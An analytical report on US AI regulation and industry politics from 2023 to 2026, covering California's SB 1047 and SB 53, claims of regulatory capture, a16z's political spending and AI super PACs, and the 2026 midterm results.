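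### Can a rule that exempts small companies favour large ones?

The NVCA (2024), the trade association of American venture capitalists, told California's legislature that more than 4,200 AI startups in the state had raised money since 2020. Hardly any of them could have been planning a model large enough to fall under SB 1047.

Peter Goettler, chief executive of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, made the general claim behind the opposition, that rules based on a model's size or computing power inherently favour large companies over newcomers. Mowshowitz answered him in 2025 in *AI #132 Part 2*. Mowshowitz agrees that regulation typically favours large companies, but he calls this version of the argument a "zombie lie", because a rule that applies only to large developers cannot favour them over the small ones it exempts.

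Goettler thought AI's future too uncertain for comprehensive regulation. Mowshowitz's second point was that this would be a good objection to rules on particular uses of AI, which a16z advocates, whereas people worried about catastrophe want to leave ordinary uses alone. A rule on AI in hiring applies to every company that sells a hiring tool, including a startup with two founders, while a rule on training runs above 10^26 FLOP applies to a handful of laboratories. a16z can answer that it wants rules on use that punish misconduct without demanding paperwork in advance, which would cost a careful startup little. But a firm concerned mainly with how many startups are regulated would still oppose rules on use first.

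Mowshowitz's argument is sound for the direct burden, but safety laws can also hurt startups indirectly. Under SB 1047, the original developer would have remained responsible for cheap modifications by others. The Assembly committee doubted that any developer could guarantee that a model would stay safe after so much fine-tuning by others. The change to "reasonable care" eased that problem but did not remove it. A cautious developer might have stopped publishing the weights of its largest models, and startups that build on open weights would have lost access to those models even though the law did not cover the startups.

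Thresholds can also change. Regulators could not have lowered SB 1047's dollar floors, but a later legislature could have, and it may find it easier to lower a number in an existing law than to pass a new one. This risk is a reason to watch amendments, but as an objection to the bill it would apply to almost any law, however narrow.

The more serious problem is that SB 1047 would have added to the costs of startups that grew to compete with the leading laboratories. A startup that adapts other companies' models might never have reached the law's threshold, but one that set out to challenge OpenAI would have had to cross it, perhaps before it had any revenue. For a company spending over $100 million on computing, a delayed release would again matter more than the expense of complying.

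### Where the AI companies stood

OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047. Elon Musk, whose company xAI was about a year old, supported it. Anthropic offered its support if Senator Scott Wiener amended the bill, and Mowshowitz traces many of the August changes to Anthropic's suggestions. After those changes, Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Wiener's office said in *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024) that OpenAI had not criticised any provision of the bill.

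The companies with the most to gain from keeping newcomers out tried to stop the bill, which is strong evidence against Midha's charge of capture. Their opposition does not prove that the bill would have been harmless to startups, since a company can misjudge its interests or oppose a rule that would hurt its rivals more than itself.

Anthropic already had a written safety policy, so a law requiring one could have given it the kind of advantage that the former congressional staffer described to Wei and colleagues. But the August changes made the bill easier to comply with, for newcomers as well as for Anthropic, and a company trying to raise its rivals' costs would be unlikely to ask for such changes.

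David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI and crypto, revived the accusation in October 2025. He wrote on X that Anthropic was using fear to capture regulation, and blamed it for a wave of state laws that he said was damaging startups. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that startups were among its most important customers and that harming them would make no sense. He also pointed out that SB 53, the California law that Anthropic had supported that year, exempted companies with revenue below $500 million from its most demanding duties. Anthropic's revenue was well above that threshold. The exemption answers most of Sacks's charge, which was about startups. Anthropic may still gain if the law forces Google or xAI to adopt practices that it already follows, but that would be an advantage over other large companies.

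### The veto and the laws that followed

The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 48 votes to 16, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. According to Longterm Wiki's *SB 1047*, he objected that the bill regulated models by size and cost rather than use, so it would have missed small models in risky settings and over-regulated large ones in harmless settings. a16z could welcome Newsom's focus on use, but a law that addressed his concern about small models would have reached many more startups.

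Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, exactly a year after the veto. In *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), the Office of the Governor of California presented it as a way to build public trust while innovation continued. The law has been in force since January 2026 and has two tiers. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP must publish basic information about it on release and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. If the developer also has revenue above $500 million a year, it must publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk. The law does not require outside audits. An earlier version would have required them from 2030, a date the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said was meant to give the auditing industry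 time to grow.

Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 has no $100 million floor on training costs. As computing gets cheaper, more companies with little revenue will enter the lower tier, so a16z's complaint about a shifting threshold applies better to SB 53 than to SB 1047. But these companies' duties to publish information about new models and report critical incidents are light, because many developers already publish similar information when they release a model and critical incidents should be rare. A startup that fine-tunes someone else's model has neither duty unless it uses more than 10^26 FLOP of its own computing.

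New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require frontier developers with revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Fines for a first violation can reach $1 million. Alex Bores sponsored the act in the Assembly, and a super PAC funded by a16z later opposed his run for Congress. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same date as the RAISE Act and imposes similar duties. From 2028, it also requires large frontier developers to undergo an annual independent audit, which is probably the most expensive duty in any of the three laws.

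California and New York set their revenue threshold almost exactly at the level where Appenzeller, the a16z investor, had said most companies can cope with compliance. When Newsom signed SB 53, McCune, the firm's head of government affairs, acknowledged that the law made some allowance for startups. He still criticised it for regulating development instead of harmful use, and said its greatest danger was the precedent it set for fifty different state regimes that startups could not afford to follow.

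If all fifty states passed AI safety laws that exempted small companies, the laws would cost those companies little, though a startup approaching $500 million in revenue would have reason to worry about the differences between them. Fifty different state laws on how companies use AI would cost small firms much more, because those laws would apply from a firm's first sale. Yet regulating harmful use is the part of AI policy that a16z wants to leave to the states.

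## The political campaign and its results, 2023 to 2026

a16z entered electoral politics before it had a name for its cause. In December 2023, seven months before the Little Tech Agenda, Horowitz announced on the firm's website that it would start backing political candidates and would judge them only on technology, whatever their party.

Most of the early money went to crypto. a16z was one of the main donors to Fairshake, a super PAC, along with the crypto companies Coinbase and Ripple. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, but may not give money to candidates or coordinate with them. *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* (Piper, 2026) lists three candidates who lost after Fairshake spent money against them in 2024: Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio ($40 million), Senate candidate Katie Porter of California ($10 million), and Representative Jamaal Bowman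 of New York ($2 million).

Fairshake's part in those defeats is uncertain. Brown lost by less than four points in a state that Donald Trump carried by eleven, and pro-Israel groups spent far more against Bowman than Fairshake did. But Piper thinks the results probably made other candidates reluctant to regulate crypto. Fairshake could have had this effect without deciding any race, as long as politicians believed it might decide theirs.

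### The endorsement of Trump

Andreessen and Horowitz endorsed Trump on a podcast on 16 July 2024, eleven days after they published the agenda. Horowitz said Trump was the right choice "for Little Tech". Fortune reported that they gave three main reasons.

The first was President Biden's proposed 25% tax on unrealised gains, which would have applied to people worth more than $100 million. Andreessen called it the final straw. The second was Biden's executive order on AI, which Andreessen said would create "an OPEC of AI", a reference to the cartel of oil-exporting countries. He also said that White House officials had told the pair that the government could classify whole areas of mathematics, as it had once classified nuclear physics. The third was crypto, where they accused the Securities and Exchange Commission of trying to crush the industry through repeated enforcement cases.

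The AI argument was the weakest of the three. Biden's order made developers of the largest models report their training plans and safety tests to the government, but it did not require a licence or stop anyone from building a model. The remark about mathematics comes from Andreessen's account of a private conversation and, even if accurate, was a threat rather than a policy.

Horowitz said in October 2024 that he would also donate to groups supporting Kamala Harris, a family friend, but he did not withdraw his endorsement of Trump.

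### What the Trump administration delivered

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day in office. The founders wanted this, but Trump had promised it before they endorsed him, so their endorsement can't explain it.

Several people from the firm then took government posts. Sriram Krishnan, a former general partner, became a White House adviser on AI, and Scott Kupor, a long-serving managing partner, became head of the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal employment. Trump also nominated Brian Quintenz, head of policy at a16z's crypto arm, to lead the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which would regulate much of the crypto market. The White House withdrew the nomination in the autumn of 2025 after the founders of a rival crypto company objected. The firm clearly had access to officials, as Bloomberg Law's reporting on its calls with them also suggests, but other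 donors could still block what it wanted.

The firm got much of what it had asked for on crypto. The Securities and Exchange Commission dropped its case against Coinbase, in which a16z had invested early. In July 2025 Trump signed the GENIUS Act, which set federal rules for stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold a fixed value against the dollar. Many Democrats voted for it. Fear of Fairshake may have moved some of them, though banks and regulators had their own reasons for wanting the clarity the act gave them. A broader bill on crypto markets, the Clarity Act, passed the House but failed in the Senate in September 2026, according to *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms* (Grigera Naón, 2026).

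### The attempt to override state AI laws

a16z had much less success with its main request on AI, federal pre-emption of state laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. a16z supported the idea, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the provision. An attempt to attach a similar one to the annual defence bill failed later that year.

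Trump then acted without Congress. His executive order of 11 December 2025 told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order also denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a national standard that would place few burdens on companies. In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that federal regulation would override a law like Colorado's where the two conflicted.

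None of these measures is a statute. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to pre-empt state law. By the end of November 2026, neither the task force nor the commission's theory had led to a court ruling that settled the question.

The pressure may still have helped weaken Colorado's AI Act, which Perault had criticised for its risk assessments. Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over the law, and on 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mainly on giving people notice. The timing suggests that the lawsuits mattered. But Polis had voiced doubts when he signed the original law in 2024, and the legislature had already delayed it once, so Colorado might have weakened it anyway.

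Other states went ahead with AI laws. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in the same month as Trump's order, and Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law that requires audits. In Utah, the White House pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator, to drop an AI transparency bill. According to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), Fiefia campaigned against money from AI super PACs and won his state Senate race in June.

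### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

The sharpest reversal came from the administration the founders had helped to elect. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls (rules on what companies may supply to foreigners) to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. An executive order that month had set up a voluntary system for giving the government early access to powerful models and expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. OpenAI also limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. An October analysis in Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice.

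In 2024 the founders had complained that officials acted on crypto case by case instead of under clear rules. The Commerce Department treated Anthropic in much the same way. A startup that had built its product on either model would have lost access to that model for nearly three weeks, which is the harm a16z had warned SB 1047 might cause. Under SB 1047, though, the state would first have had to persuade a court.

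Mike Masnick criticized this contradiction in Techdirt. Venture capitalists had said they were backing Trump to protect AI, but his government interfered with it more directly than Biden's had. The criticism is fair when applied to the AI argument, the part of the endorsement most directly concerned with government control over who may build a model. It doesn't show that the founders chose badly by their own standards, because Andreessen had said that the tax moved him most, and the tax did not pass. But the tax had made no progress in Congress under Biden either, so Trump's victory may have made little difference to its fate.

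The firm could answer that it never endorsed everything the administration later did, and that a different president might have done more. Nobody can test the second claim. The first is reasonable, but it means the firm's access to officials did not secure the AI policy outcome it cared about, a government that leaves model development alone.

### Leading the Future and its donors

In August 2025 a16z helped launch Leading the Future, a super PAC meant to do for AI what Fairshake, with which it shares a strategist, had done for crypto. According to Citation Needed, software engineer Molly White's newsletter on technology money in politics, Leading the Future passes money to one committee for Democrats and another for Republicans. It backs friendly candidates and opposes those who favour stricter oversight. Its central aim is a single federal framework that would override stronger state rules.

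The group's largest donations came from a few donors. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports from election filings that Andreessen and Horowitz gave $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million. In the first quarter of 2026, all of the group's $25 million income came from a16z and its two founders, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). At that point the group said it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million. By July, Citation Needed could trace only $75.8 million to the three super PACs. The network also includes a non-profit that doesn't have to name its donors.

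A campaign for small companies therefore shares a political fund with the president of one of the largest AI developers. Leading the Future is open about this. In the launch statement that Piper quotes, it called itself "a coalition of leading AI companies and innovators", with no mention of Little Tech.

The alliance makes some sense on pre-emption, because a single federal rulebook could save money for both startups and OpenAI. Their interests differ on who should be exempt. A law that covers only developers with large revenues imposes costs on OpenAI but not on most startups, so a group that spoke only for startups would have little reason to make such a law its first target.

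The opposing network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards, and Citation Needed reports that its money comes chiefly from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) adds that Anthropic gave millions to an associated non-profit on condition that none of it went to elections, while Dario Amodei personally gave $1 million to the network. Critics make the rope-ladder charge against Anthropic here too, but the incumbents are not united, since OpenAI's president is funding the other side.

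### The race against Alex Bores

Leading the Future chose Alex Bores as its first major target. Bores, a New York state Assembly member who co-wrote the RAISE Act, was seeking the Democratic nomination for a Manhattan seat in Congress. The campaign spent more opposing him than on any other fight, although his law exempts nearly every startup. a16z's objection to a patchwork of state laws still applies, but the large laboratories had the most to gain from his defeat.

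According to Sataua, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge puts the two sides' combined spending at $21.3 million, almost $2 million less than the sum of Sataua's figures. Either way, more of the AI money was spent supporting Bores than opposing him. Outside groups of every kind spent more than $40 million, making the race the most expensive House primary of the cycle.

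Bores's loss on 23 June 2026 meant that Leading the Future had kept one critic out of Congress, but the winner, Micah Lasher, held similar views. Lasher, a fellow Assembly member, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on new data centres.

It is unclear whether Leading the Future's attacks hurt or helped Bores. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash took him to within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin has an interest in this reading. Bores's rise also coincided with about $15 million of advertising in his favour, so it is hard to separate the effect of the backlash from that of the advertising. When Axios asked Josh Vlasto, a co-founder of Leading the Future, about the result, he did not claim credit for it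 and said only that the group would keep backing supporters of a national framework.

Adam Kovacevich, who leads a technology trade group, told Fortune (2026) that Bores's backers had wanted to say they had elected a champion of AI regulation, but they failed too. The day before the vote, Piper had declared Leading the Future's strategy a failure. She argued that Fairshake succeeded because few voters care about crypto, whereas voters increasingly care about AI, so an attack by the industry can give them a reason to support its target.

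### The November 2026 results

White counted $79 million in spending by AI super PACs on both sides, across 68 House and Senate seats, over the whole election cycle. Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, counted only direct spending by pro-industry groups and found just over $29 million by late October. Those groups spent about $18.5 million of that supporting or opposing Republicans and about $11 million supporting or opposing Democrats.

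Very little of the money went to races that could have changed control of Congress. Before the vote, Sledge found that the two main networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries and that only 5% of AI spending had gone to contested general elections. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million unspent.

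Sataua's review of competitive races includes these four:

| Race | Money from the industry side | Money from Public First | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | None listed | Annie Andrews (Democrat) |
| Montana 1st District, House | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (Republican) | None listed | Sam Forstag (Democrat) |
| Florida 25th District, House | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (Democrat) | $857,000 for Scott Singer (Republican) | Moskowitz |
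| Nebraska, Senate | None listed | $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (Republican) | Ricketts |

The industry side spent about $5.7 million in these races, and only the $260,000 for Moskowitz backed a winner. The South Carolina figure includes money from a separate super PAC that promotes data centres. Public First lost in Florida despite spending more than three times as much as Leading the Future.

Crypto super PACs ran a separate and larger effort, spending about $170 million. Their biggest loss was in Ohio, where they spent $64 million to keep Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate, but he won. Brown had lost in 2024 after Fairshake spent $40 million against him. The failure of a larger sum two years later makes it harder to credit Fairshake with his 2024 defeat.

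Fairshake described its results much more favourably, telling an industry newsletter that it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races (about 92%). In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) separated the races by how close they were. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones, and about half of the $154.5 million it spent went to supporting losing candidates. It did better in primaries, and it helped Ricketts keep his seat in Nebraska by spending almost $13.5 million against his opponent.

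The two sides in the AI fight disagreed about what the voters had meant. Public First called the outcome "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *Was this the AI election?* that industry-backed groups had argued before the vote that AI moves few votes, and that safety groups were preparing to take credit for victories they hadn't caused. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had conceded in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

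The polls support part of each account. In a New York Times and Siena survey that let voters name any issue, fewer than 0.5% named AI or data centres as the most important. In another poll, cited in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, though more people said this of other issues. These results are compatible, because a voter can consider an issue major without ranking it first. Democrats also won heavily across the country, which is enough to explain why so many Republicans lost, regardless of who paid for their advertisements. South Carolina offers the best evidence of a backlash, because Andrews made the industry's money an issue against her opponent, whom she called "Data Center Darline", but nobody has shown how many votes that changed.

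### Pre-emption after the election

The results matter most for the bill a16z has wanted since 2025. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from imposing new requirements on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still regulate the companies and people who use AI, which is close to the division of responsibility a16z proposed.

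Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, and Trahan has already moved away from that design. On 19 November she called for a federal floor instead, Broadband Breakfast reports. Such a law would override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in place. A developer large enough to be covered would still have to comply with the strictest state's law, so the national standard would not end the patchwork of state laws.

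Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects Congress to go further in early 2027 and pass a law requiring testing and government approval for the most powerful models. Trump would have to sign it, which Hashim admits is uncertain. Government approval would in effect be a licence, the kind of rule that best fits Stigler's theory of capture.
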